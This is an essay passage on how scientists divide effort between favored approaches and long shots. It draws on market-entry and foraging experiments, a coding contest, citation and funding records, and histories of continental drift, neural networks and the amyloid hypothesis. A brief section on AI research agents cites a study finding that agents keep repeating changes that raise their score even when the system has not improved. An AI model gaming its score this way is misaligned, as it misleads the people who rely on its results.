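The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described the first of these experiments in 1988. The experimenter announces how many entrants a market can support, and the players decide at the same time, without talking, whether to enter. According to Pogrebna and Schade (2009), in *Innovation, Entry into Multiple Markets and Unobserved Heterogeneity*, the number of entrants in Kahneman's experiment stayed within two of the announced number.

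Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995), in *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players*, ran a longer version with groups of 20. Staying out paid 1 unit, and entering paid

1 + 2(c − e)

where c is the capacity and e is the number of entrants. If c is 11 and 11 people enter, each earns 1 unit, the same as someone who stays out. A twelfth entrant would lower this to −1. Nobody gains by changing their choice when either 10 or 11 people enter, so both outcomes are equilibria.

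In *The Value of Cheap-talk and Costly Signals in Coordinating Market Entry Decisions*, Sundali and Seale had three groups each play 100 rounds of a market entry game in which the capacity kept changing. The groups missed the equilibrium by an average of 2.1 people in the first ten rounds and 0.8 in the next ten. After that, the average miss stayed below one person in twenty. In Kitcher's example, a miss of the same proportion, 5 people in 100, would change the community's chance of success by less than 2 percentage points.

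The players reached this result without all thinking alike. In a related study, *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games*, Rapoport, Seale and Sundali (1995) found large differences in how individuals decided, and practice did not reduce them. The total number of entrants still fitted the equilibrium very well.

However, an equilibrium can be a poor outcome for the group. With a capacity of 8, the group earns 34 units in total at the equilibrium with seven entrants and 20 at the one with eight, but it would earn 52 if only four players entered. Sundali and Seale found no movement toward the better outcome in any of their groups or the earlier ones. In the prize game, the equilibrium puts 72 of 100 researchers on the favored approach, but the best number is 57. If scientists behave like these players, they will move to 72 as they gain experience and stay there.

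Announcing plans didn't help either. Sundali and Seale let two groups of 20 signal their intentions before each round at no cost. In 69 percent of cases, players signaled that they would enter, but they then stayed out in 40 percent of those cases. Two other groups had to pay a fine if they broke their word. They almost always kept it, but the number of entrants was not significantly closer to the equilibrium.

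### Settling into roles

A scientist usually stays with an approach for years, whereas players in these games can switch every round. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, tested whether people would eventually settle into fixed roles if the game never changed. Nine groups of six students played 100 rounds and received their earnings from four rounds chosen at random. Staying out paid $8. Entering paid $10.20 to a lone entrant, and each additional entrant lowered the payment by $2 per person, so two entrants received $8.20 each and three received $6.20 each. In the stable outcome with fixed roles, two people always enter and four always stay out.

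Three groups learned only their own earnings and didn't know they were playing with other people. They averaged between 1.65 and 2.10 entrants. Three other groups knew the payoffs and learned how many people had entered each time, and they averaged between 2.13 and 2.39. The last three groups also saw what each person had chosen, and they averaged about 2.2.

Seeing individual choices had little effect on the average number of entrants but greatly affected who entered. In two of the three groups with this information, the same two people eventually entered every round and the other four never did, starting in round 54 in one group and round 85 in the other. None of the six groups with less information had settled completely by the last ten rounds. The learning theories that Duffy and Hopkins were testing predicted no benefit from knowing who had entered, but players may have found it easier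 to stay out once they saw that particular people always entered.

Scientists have this kind of information, since publications carry names, but they get few attempts. Duffy and Hopkins ran 100 rounds in an hour, while a scientist might change approach a handful of times in a career and wait years to learn whether each choice was good. The early rounds are therefore a better guide to science than the later ones. The division in Sundali and colleagues' groups was at first off by about a tenth of the members. If the same proportion of Kitcher's hundred researchers wrongly joined the favored approach, making the division 82 to 18, the community's chance of success would fall from 81 to 77 percent.

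### More than one market, and contests of skill

Staying out of a market is a safe choice that never gets crowded, so it is not much like working on a long shot. A game with two markets of different sizes, where players can enter only one, is a closer match. In *An experimental study of coordination and learning in iterated two-market entry games* (2000), most players came to use the combined capacity to decide whether to enter. They then chose between the markets partly at random, with probabilities that depended on the difference in capacity. Groups again coordinated well.

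Pogrebna and Schade tested a harder choice, in which eight groups of 14 people could enter a small market with a high entry cost and high potential earnings, a larger one with lower costs and earnings, both, or neither. Too many people entered in most rounds, and the groups reached an exact equilibrium in only 17 of 384 rounds. The smaller the high-earning market was, the more likely it was to be overcrowded. An exact equilibrium is a demanding standard, and players had little time to learn because the markets' capacities changed every 12 rounds, although scientists also face several unequal options that keep changing.

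Scientists also differ in ability, and often overestimate their own. Camerer (1997), in *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, describes an experiment he ran with Dan Lovallo to test the effect of such overconfidence. In one version, the six highest-ranked entrants among 14 players shared $50 and all other entrants lost $10, so eleven entrants would together earn nothing. The number of entrants was typically one or two below the number at which total earnings were zero when chance determined the ranking, and one or two above it when a trivia quiz did. The players correctly predicted that so many people would enter that the average entrant would lose money, but each entrant expected to be above average.

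Chemists who overrate their skill with X-rays might therefore stay with X-rays even when they know the method is overcrowded. Overconfidence could also lead people to the long shot, if they think they alone can make it work. The quiz experiment offered no second contest, so it can't show which effect would be larger.

Pogrebna and Schade also cite a 2008 experiment by Urs Fischbacher and Christian Thöni that is closer to the priority rule, because only one entrant could win. Too many people entered, and the excess grew with the number of potential entrants. In Kitcher's game, by contrast, a larger community can more easily get someone to work on a long shot, because everyone correctly calculates how crowded the favored approach is.

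### Foraging for food in a virtual world

Experiments on group foraging give people two options that can both become crowded. Goldstone and Ashpole (2004), in *Human foraging behavior in a virtual environment*, had people collect as many food tokens as they could in a shared virtual world. The food appeared in two pools, divided 50–50, 65–35 or 80–20. If one pool gets 80 percent of the food, everyone does equally well when 80 percent of the people are there. Kitcher's simple rule for prize-seekers predicts the same kind of proportional division.

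When people divide themselves between pools of resources, too few generally go to the richer one. Roberts and Goldstone (2009), in *Sub-optimalities in group foraging and resource competition*, report that earlier research usually found this, and they found it again when they added a third pool, made travel between pools costly or changed the size of the pools. The shortfall was greater with larger pools, apparently because people competed over the whole area instead of dividing it up.

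Whether too few or too many people choose the richer option can depend on what they see. In a follow-up study, *Knowledge of resources and competitors in human foraging* (Goldstone, Ashpole and Roberts, 2005), too few people went to the richer pool when they could see the other people but not the food. Too many went there when they could see the food but not the other people. Scientists would be in the second position if they knew which approach was more promising but not how many colleagues were already working on it.

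Foragers make a mistake when too few of them go to the richer pool, but a similar bias could help a scientific community. The prize game's equilibrium has too many people on the favored approach, so a bias toward the poorer option would move the community closer to its optimum. It is uncertain whether scientists have such a bias. Foragers who wander or choose carelessly tend to spread out evenly, which puts too many of them at the poorer pool, but scientists probably choose a research program with more care. Foragers also find out where the food is within seconds, much faster than scientists learn which approach is better.

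### Sharing solutions during a contest

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, ran a two-week contest to solve a real problem from Harvard Medical School, whereas the games above don't involve solving a problem. The task was to write a program that could quickly and accurately identify the parts of a large number of genetic sequences. The 733 people who signed up were members of TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests, and 44 percent were professionals.

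Boudreau and Lakhani matched people by skill, then randomly divided them into three groups of about 245. Everyone could submit programs as often as they liked and got a score for each one. In the closed group, people saw only one another's scores and ranks. In the open group, they could immediately read the full code of every submission. The third group was closed for the first week and open for the second.

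Each group competed for $1,000 a week. In the closed group, all of it went to the five people with the best final programs. In the open group, the top five got half, and the rest went to the people whose code they said they had used. Three experts then checked which of ten basic techniques each program contained, and counted each different combination as one approach.

| | Closed | Closed, then open | Open |
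|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The open group tried 30 percent fewer approaches than the closed group and produced the best program. People in the open group also reported working fewer hours, an average of 10 compared with 14.

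The open group tried fewer approaches partly because it had 28 percent fewer active members. Both groups tried just under 0.6 approaches per active member, but a smaller group should overlap less and so try more per member, as Boudreau and Lakhani point out. The open group's programs were also more concentrated, about as if they had been spread evenly over 7 approaches instead of 10, and all of them used approaches whose best score was above the median for the whole experiment. Sharing therefore probably narrowed the search, though by less than the full 30 percent.

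The difference in the best score is harder to interpret, because there was only one group in each condition and one exceptional programmer could have changed the result. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that sharing generally leads to better solutions. They think sharing worked here because people found the best approach early enough for others to improve it, but that on other problems sharing could keep everyone on an inferior approach.

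The contest also favored approaches that showed results quickly. Participants got a score within the two weeks and made four fifths of their visits to other people's code in the first week. An approach that needed years of work before it scored well would have attracted nobody in either group, so the experiment can't show how sharing affects support for that kind of long shot.

### AI agents

Researchers have begun to run similar tests on AI agents, programs built on language models that can carry out tasks by themselves. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) had agents compete for a limited resource, as in the market-entry game, and found that they coordinated no better than people or simple computer strategies. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) describes a traffic experiment in which agents did better. Simulated travelers chose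 between two routes for 20 days and eventually divided so that both routes took equally long.

AI agents that do research usually get a score for their results but no reward for avoiding a crowded approach. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), separate runs of the same model on the same task reached very different levels of performance and then stopped improving for long periods. Each run mostly kept refining its own type of solution, even when other runs had found much better ones. Isolation produced variety among the runs, as it did among the programmers in the closed group, but some runs wasted much of their computing time.

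Agents can also narrow their search within a single project. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) classified the methods that teams of agents proposed for fixing ten kinds of unwanted behavior in AI models. Most teams settled on one type of method partway through, but three kept exploring to the end. On average, the later, less varied phase added only about a fifth of the final score. The teams may have settled too early, or the easiest gains may just have come first. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) gives a reason to worry about early settling, since agents can keep repeating the kinds of change that reliably raise their score even when the system they work on has not improved.

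*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), the study closest to the open contest, follows two agents with a shared table of results through about 10,000 machine-learning experiments. The agents first explored differently, and a measure of the difference between their choices reached 0.48. It then fell to about 0.13 as both moved to the same high-scoring component. The range of designs they tried shrank sharply during one such period of convergence, and widened again when the system's "diversity budgets" pushed them to explore.

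## What publication and funding records show

Papers, citations and grants record what scientists choose to work on throughout their careers. Some of the best records come from biomedicine, because the US National Library of Medicine labels the abstracts in its MEDLINE collection with the chemicals they concern.

### Familiar and new combinations of chemicals

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, used about 6.5 million of these abstracts to build a network of chemicals, linking any two that appeared in the same article. By 2008 the network had 181,078 chemicals and about 85 million links. The researchers then sorted the links in every article from 1983 to 2008 into three main kinds. A *repeat* joins two chemicals that were linked in an earlier article. A *new* link joins two known chemicals for the first time, and a *jump* involves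 a chemical that is new to the network.

Repeats made up 85.8 percent of the links, new links 12.4 percent and jumps 1.8 percent. These shares hardly changed over 25 years, although the number of untried pairs per known link grew from 22 to 188. Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists increasingly prefer what they already know, even if most untried pairs are not worth studying. But the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of chemicals, and there is no reason to think the number of worthwhile pairs grows as fast.

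A press release on this work, *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), reports that scientists were six times more likely to do "repeat" research than to create new links. The figure counts links between chemicals, not studies. An article about one new chemical and nine familiar ones contains 45 pairs, and 36 of them join two familiar chemicals. If earlier articles had already joined all 36, this one would count as 80 percent repetition even though its subject is new. So the 85.8 percent is not the share of scientists who work on favored approaches.

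Foster and colleagues also compared what the different kinds of project earned. Articles from 1983 to 2002 that contained only repeats received 8.38 citations on average. Those with at least one new link received 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. The rarer kinds of research also had more variable results. Projects that failed completely left no article, so nobody can tell from these data how often each kind fails. Instead, Foster and colleagues calculated how often risky projects would have to succeed to earn as many citations as safe ones:

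- A project with a new link needs at least 76 percent of a repeat project's chance of publication.
- A project with a new chemical needs at least 65 percent of it.

They think the real chances are lower, so a scientist who wanted only citations would stick to repeats. They suggest that some scientists take risks anyway because of exceptional rewards. Jumps and new links were more common in the most-cited articles and in articles by winners of 137 scientific prizes. This fits Gross and Bergstrom's argument that a few large prizes encourage risk. However, prize committees choose people whose risks succeeded, and famous scientists can fail more often without ruining their careers, so the pattern doesn't show that hope of a prize made anyone take a risk.

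If risky projects really bring less reward on average, the community could have too many people on them, too few, or the right number. The best division depends on what one more person would add to each approach, but citation records give averages. In Kitcher's example, the best division is 57 to 43, where the favored approach yields 0.99 percentage points of success per researcher and the long shot only 0.62. These averages are equal at 72 to 28, where the favored approach has too many people.

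### Conservative choices and the speed of discovery

Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, tried to measure directly how inefficient these choices are. They treated science as a series of experiments that gradually uncover a network of links between molecules. Their measure of efficiency, as Ball explains in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*, is the total number of experiments scientists perform before they find a given proportion of the links known today.

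Biomedical scientists mostly studied molecules already central to the network and their close neighbors, and this preference grew stronger over the years. Rzhetsky and colleagues used a supercomputer to test thousands of other strategies. Unlike the scientists' strategy, the efficient ones involved more risk and more distant connections as the field aged. Staying close to well-known molecules works in a young field, where many experiments are likely to succeed, but it slows discovery in a mature one.

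This supports the assumption of diminishing returns, under which only later arrivals should leave the favored approach. It is also the most direct evidence that scientists concentrate *too much*. The evidence is seriously limited, though, because the network includes only links that scientists found by choosing conservatively. The comparison can therefore show that they could have found those links sooner, but not what they missed.

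The measure also counts every link equally, though another fact about a molecule involved in many diseases may be worth more than a fact about an obscure one. Rzhetsky and colleagues already had the finished network when they compared strategies, but a biologist in 1985 could not have known which of the thousands of strategies would turn out best.

*On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* (He and Zhang, 2009) found a similar preference in three decades of discoveries about how the genes and proteins of baker's yeast interact. Researchers favored familiar subjects over new ones, which slowed innovation. But they also tended to study the important subjects first, so some of the later concentration on familiar subjects may have been justified.

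### How far scientists move

*Scientists' bounded mobility on the epistemic landscape* (Zhang, Liu and Xia, 2023) maps real papers, unlike the invented landscape that Weisberg and Muldoon's simulated researchers explored. One program converted each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, and a second used these numbers to place similar papers close together on a flat map. The map of computer science covers about 4.4 million papers from 1958 to 2019. Zhang and colleagues traced the careers of 180,339 computer scientists with at least ten papers, treating each career as a walk from one paper to the next.

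Most steps were short, and scientists hardly ever took the very long steps that foraging animals often mix with many short ones. When Zhang and colleagues divided the map into 400 squares, 24 percent of papers fell in the same square as the author's previous paper, compared with 18 percent when they shuffled the order of each author's papers. Scientists also kept returning to the squares they had visited most. The number of different squares grew as the number of papers to the power of 0.64, so someone who wrote ten times as many papers visited only about 4.4 times as many squares.

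Zhang and colleagues found similar patterns in five other fields, including physics and biology. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Analysis shows that scientists change their research interest in patterns* (2017) describes a separate study of physicists, in which larger changes of research interest over a career were also rarer.

The landscape models are therefore roughly right that researchers move in small steps, but the researchers in those models have no home topic to return to. The records fit less well with Kitcher's models, in which a chemist can switch from X-rays to model-building as soon as the odds favor it. If scientists rarely move far, they may be slow to leave a crowded approach for a very different one. The division of labor would then change mainly through newcomers' choices.

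Zhang and colleagues' map shows where scientists work but not how important each area is. A crowded area might be important or merely fashionable. They also compared scientists' range with their success. Those who covered more of the map produced more disruptive papers, meaning papers that later researchers tend to cite without also citing the work they built on, but received fewer citations per paper. Scientists with a medium range were the most likely to combine many papers with many citations. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a scientist who wants citations has little reason to cover a wide range.

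Scientists may also keep to familiar topics because they don't know what has been found elsewhere. According to *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research*, scientists combine only a small percentage of the known facts about compounds, genes and diseases into new discoveries, and they do so more often when the facts were close together in the citation network. This supports Muldoon and Weisberg's assumption that researchers see only part of their field, although facts that belong together are also more likely to share citations.

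### When a leading scientist dies

These records don't show what would happen if the division of labor changed. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied one such change in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely with similar subfields whose leading scientists lived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8 percent more. These outsiders' papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

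An early death usually has nothing to do with how promising a subfield's ideas are, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of cautious and adventurous scientists. It suggests that a leader's presence had discouraged some good work. Researchers in Kitcher's models care only about how many others are using an approach, but here it also mattered who the others were, as Rubin and Schneider suggested.

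The outsiders must have given up other work to enter the subfield, though, and nobody knows what it would have produced. Their success shows that the subfield had room for new ideas, but not that science as a whole gained from their move.

### Funding that tolerates early failure

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares two ways of funding life-science research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, funds people instead of specific projects. It tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and lets its researchers change direction. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, have shorter review cycles, require results that the applicant defines in advance, and are harder to renew after a failure.

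The researchers the charity funded produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists with NIH grants. They also published more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier ones, as one would expect if they were taking more risks. Their topics moved further from their previous work.

Tolerance of failure may not explain the whole difference, because the charity also chooses its researchers carefully and funds them generously. Azoulay and colleagues matched the two groups on their past records, but the charity's selectors may have seen promise that those records don't show. The comparison is still good evidence that scientists' caution depends partly on how they are funded. James Evans, who worked on the chemical networks, drew a similar conclusion in the 2015 press release. He proposed either funding scientists regardless of their project, so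 that each could spread risk over several, or rewarding whole groups, as Bell Labs once did.

Such funding lets a scientist keep working on a long shot, but it doesn't show which long shots have too few people. A hundred scientists with secure funding could all move to the same new topic.

### Racing for priority

In *Scooped!*, the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein tested how strictly the priority rule holds in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These researchers deposit their structures in a public database, usually before they publish. Hill and Stein used the deposits to find teams that had independently completed the same structure, and compared those that published first with those that came second.

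The second team was almost as likely as the first to publish its work, but less likely to publish in a leading journal. It received about a fifth fewer citations, or about 44 percent of the two teams' combined total. Being scooped had only modest effects on later careers. The comparison leaves out teams that gave up before depositing a structure, so the full harm from losing a race may be greater.

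A smaller penalty for coming second gives researchers less reason to avoid a crowded project. In Kleinberg and Oren's example, equal sharing of credit leads one of the two researchers to choose the less important project if it is more than 75 percent as important as the other. If the winner gets full credit and the loser gets 80 percent as much, one of them chooses the less important project only if it is more than 95 percent as important. The incentive to avoid crowded projects that Kitcher and Strevens describe may therefore be weak in this field. But researchers act on what they expect, so the incentive would be stronger if they fear being scooped more than they need to.

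Races to publish first can also lower the quality of the work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein structure was likely to be before anyone had solved it. The more promising structures attracted more competition, and teams finished them faster but with lower quality by the field's standard measures. This pattern was weaker among groups whose members had less need to publish first.

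In Kitcher's return function, adding people to an approach never makes its result worse. But if competition makes researchers rush, the favored approach loses some of its advantage as it becomes crowded, and the best division may have more people on the long shot than his formula gives.

### AI tools and the range of topics

The largest recent study of how scientists choose topics is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in Nature in 2026 by Hao, Xu and colleagues. It examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model trained to recognize papers that used AI identified 310,957 of them. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

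But the AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues placed each paper in a 768-dimensional space according to its content, drew batches of AI papers and of other papers, and measured the diameter of each batch. The median diameter was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers. It was also smaller in each of the six sciences and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22 percent less.

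Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied". This claim goes further than their measurement, which compares AI papers with other papers rather than comparing science with and without AI. AI papers are only 0.75 percent of the total. If scientists wrote them in addition to their usual work, science as a whole would cover at least as wide a range of topics as before. The range would shrink only if AI drew scientists away from topics that nobody else then took up.

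Papers that share a technique also share vocabulary, which probably places them closer together regardless of topic. A comparison with papers that share another technique, such as X-ray crystallography, would show how much of the difference is due to AI. The most common methods in the AI papers include support vector machines and principal component analysis, statistical techniques that long predate chatbots. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect, and call their results for recent generative AI preliminary.

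They attribute the narrowing to scientists adopting AI in topics that had more data. They found that funding priorities and a topic's original impact had little to do with where scientists adopted it. If that is right, an AI tool that supplies data on neglected topics should broaden research.

In July 2021 researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, an AI system. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins that already had one. They found no such shift in early drug development so far. Because the release was sudden, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than Hao and colleagues have, but it concerns a single tool in a field unusually well suited to it.

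The effect may also depend on how capable the AI is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which weak or moderate AI makes familiar topics easier to study, so scientists do more incremental work. They pursue more novel research only when AI is sufficiently capable.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI were on average more novel and more highly cited than others, though the result depended on how researchers used AI. This can be true even if AI papers as a group cover a narrower range of topics. For example, a hundred papers might each combine ideas in a new way but all use the same large dataset.

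AI systems that propose research ideas show a similar narrowing. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compares their ideas with an equal number of human papers from the same research areas. On a measure of breadth, the AI ideas averaged 0.554 and the human papers 0.599, a difference of 7.5 percent. The AI ideas were narrower in all 12 broad fields except mathematics. If scientists all took their ideas from such systems, their work would probably overlap more, much as it did in Fazelpour and colleagues' simulations when an AI tool gave every scientist the same advice.

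Individual scientists show little sign so far of having become narrower. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) looks for changes after 2022 in subfields that had already used AI heavily. The breadth of researchers' earlier work rose slightly and its depth fell slightly relative to other subfields, but both estimates are compatible with no change. Even a clear rise in individual breadth would not show whether science as a whole had narrowed, because researchers who each work on more topics may all be choosing the same ones.

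## Historical cases of minority approaches

Following one approach over several decades gives a better idea of what would have happened if the few people working on it had given up than publication records do. Small minorities kept working on continental drift and neural networks, and both approaches later prevailed. Critics say too few Alzheimer's researchers worked on alternatives to the favored approach. Joseph Priestley's defense of phlogiston failed completely.

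### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single land mass and since drifted apart. The American geologist Frank Taylor had published a similar theory two years earlier, but most of his colleagues ignored it. Wegener was harder to ignore because he had much more evidence, including matching rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* describes the reaction to his theory as "militantly hostile", though he won a few converts.

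Continental drift looked unlikely partly because geophysicists had calculated that moving a continent would take impossibly large forces. But Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, argues that geologists did not reject drift for lack of a mechanism, and that their older theories were in trouble too. Many had explained mountains as wrinkles on a cooling, shrinking Earth, an explanation that became hard to believe once they knew that radioactive rocks produce heat. In 1921 Reginald Daly complained of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building", and in 1926 Chester Longwell thought drift might solve some puzzles.

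Kitcher considers two ways to judge how geologists divided their effort over continental drift. If accepting drift was as reasonable as rejecting it, they should have been more evenly divided. If the physical arguments made drift implausible, a small minority was better for the community, even though its members were irrational. Oreskes's evidence favors the first view, so geology probably had too few people working on drift.

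The most persistent of them was Alexander du Toit, a South African. In 1923 a grant from the Carnegie Institution of Washington allowed him to visit South America, where he found rocks that closely matched those in South Africa. From 1927 he worked for the diamond company De Beers, so his income did not depend on what other geologists thought of drift. In 1937 he published a book defending the theory. By then the British geologist Arthur Holmes had suggested that slow currents of hot rock inside the Earth could carry the continents. His proposal outlined an answer to the physical objection, but it converted few people.

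Most geologists accepted continental drift only in the 1960s, after new measurements of the magnetism of old rocks and new surveys of the ocean floor. Navies paid for much of the ocean research, for reasons unrelated to drift. Frankel describes in *The Continental Drift Controversy* a sixty-year debate that ended with the acceptance of plate tectonics, the modern theory of moving continents. Pellegrini (2019) disputes in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate* the usual account that irrefutable evidence settled the matter by itself, because experts also had to agree on what the evidence meant.

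These measurements would probably have led to plate tectonics even if du Toit had given up. It might have taken longer, since he and a few others had kept a detailed theory ready for geologists to test. That work took up only part of a few careers. But fifty more geologists working on drift in 1930 might not have achieved much, because nobody could yet survey the ocean floor in enough detail. The chance of success depended less on the number of people, the variable in Kitcher's return function, than on instruments developed for other purposes.

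### Neural networks

Neural networks also had to wait for better tools. A neural network is a set of simple connected units that researchers train on examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed an early version called the perceptron. The rival approach was symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules.

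The US military funded both approaches. According to Communications of the ACM, the Navy paid for Rosenblatt's laboratory, while the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research supported the early work of Marvin Minsky, a leader of symbolic AI. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent far more on symbolic AI than the Navy spent on Rosenblatt, according to a Navy research director cited in KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*.

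In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book-length mathematical critique of the perceptron. They showed, for example, that a network with one layer of adjustable connections cannot tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can, but nobody then had a practical way to train them. IISc's *The Perceptron* reports that funding fell after the book appeared, and that Rosenblatt's death in 1971 delayed the work further.

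In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1991) disputes the account that later became standard, in which Minsky and Papert had shown that neural networks could not make progress, so researchers had to abandon them. He argues that scientists can always interpret technical evidence in more than one way, and that a controversy closes when one side gathers more allies and resources. In a later article, he attributes the standard account to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own authority and ways of distributing money. If he is right, the odds against neural networks in 1970 looked worse than the mathematics justified.

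Many of those who continued worked outside AI. Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson studied networks as models of the mind and brain, Teuvo Kohonen was an engineer in Finland, and Kunihiko Fukushima worked for Japan's public broadcaster. They could build careers in fields where their work was judged by other standards. In Kitcher's models, by contrast, everyone working on a long shot tries to solve the same problem as the majority.

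Interest in neural networks revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called back-propagation could train networks with several layers. At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun and his colleagues used it to read handwritten digits, and banks later used their system to read checks. But by the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers preferred other methods, and neural networks were a long shot again. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funds small groups of researchers for years at a time, started a program under Hinton that helped keep the minority together.

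In 2012, Hinton and two of his students won a contest to label photographs with this approach. Their network's five best guesses missed the right label 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the best rival. Like LeCun's network of 1989, it used back-propagation and looked for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. But it learned from 1.2 million pictures instead of 7,291, and had about 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000. Training took less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

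Most of the difference between 1989 and 2012 was therefore in data and computing power. Hinton's team also used some newer techniques, but they remarked that faster chips and larger datasets alone would improve their results further. They beat their rivals, who had the same pictures and could have bought the same graphics cards, because their minority approach could make use of both.

More researchers might not have brought this success forward by much. A reader commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that neural networks could not have worked twenty years earlier, because they would have needed more silicon than anyone could afford. A community in this position gains more from having a few people maintain the skills than from splitting its researchers evenly, as long as others can join quickly once the tools improve. Others did join quickly in this case, and neural networks became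 the main approach to AI within a few years.

### The amyloid hypothesis

Amyloid beta is a protein fragment that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. According to the amyloid hypothesis, its build-up starts the disease and the other damage follows. *Inconsistencies and Controversies Surrounding the Amyloid Hypothesis of Alzheimer's Disease* recounts that before the mid-1980s, the field had dozens of theories and none dominated. Amyloid then became the favored approach for a good reason. Some families develop the disease in middle age, and they carry mutations that affect how the body makes amyloid.

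Critics think Alzheimer's research then concentrated far too much on amyloid. APM Reports (2019) found that grant money went overwhelmingly to amyloid in the 1990s and early 2000s, which stifled other theories. An article quoted in *Alzheimer's II* reports that projects mentioning amyloid later received about half of the NIH's Alzheimer's research funding in one year. This share overstates the concentration, since a project on inflammation may also mention amyloid. Clinical trials are easier to classify. *The Evolution of Randomized Clinical Trial Designs to Assess Therapeutics* (Aumont, Therriault and colleagues, 2025) reviews published trials, and *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* (Guth, 2026) uses a public registry.

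| Trials | Share that targeted amyloid |
|---|---|
| Published 2007–2024 (Aumont and colleagues) | 36% |
| Published 2019–2021 (Aumont and colleagues) | 20% |
| Ended 2010–2026 (Guth) | 31% |
| The 12 largest of those that ended 2010–2026 (Guth) | 11 of 12 |

Companies therefore tried many approaches, but almost all of their largest bets were on amyloid.

Researchers pursuing other approaches describe a struggle for money. One whose experiments pointed to a different fragment of the same parent protein writes on the Good Science Project website that he or she had to fight for NIH grants and for space in leading journals. *Infectious hypothesis of Alzheimer disease* reports that researchers who suspected an infection received a negligible part of the NIH's $2.3 billion for Alzheimer's research, and that very few people in the field were microbiologists.

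The bioethicist Simon Kolstoe blames competitive funding, which funds whoever argues best that their approach is the most promising. Under this system, crowding may not push people toward a long shot as it does in Kitcher's prize game. If the budget for an approach grows with the number of people who believe in it, each newcomer takes much less away from the others.

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that some of the supposed rivals are compatible with it. *In Defense Of The Amyloid Hypothesis* points out that infections, poor sleep and the main genetic risk factor could all cause the disease by increasing amyloid or slowing its removal. If so, the success of these approaches is correlated with that of the favored one, and working on them protects less against its failure than it seems to.

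Guth also counts 344 trials of other kinds of treatment, almost all of which failed too. He still blames institutions, because companies began all 12 of the largest trials after journals had published other theories. But almost any disease has a published alternative theory, and drugs based on two of the theories Guth lists have since failed in trials. Those failures don't settle whether institutions are to blame, because an idea that had twenty years of poorly funded laboratory work behind it may have reached patients in a worse form than it would have with more support.

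Guth suggests another explanation for the failures, which is that treatment came too late. Changes in the brain begin 15 to 25 years before symptoms, but most trials treated people who already had symptoms. Trials of different drugs could then have failed for the same reason, so varying the target was not enough to make the approaches independent. In 2025 a follow-up study of people with inherited mutations gave the first evidence that removing amyloid before symptoms may delay dementia. The antibody it used had failed in people who already had symptoms. A larger trial of early treatment, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, was still under way in September, according to Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026).

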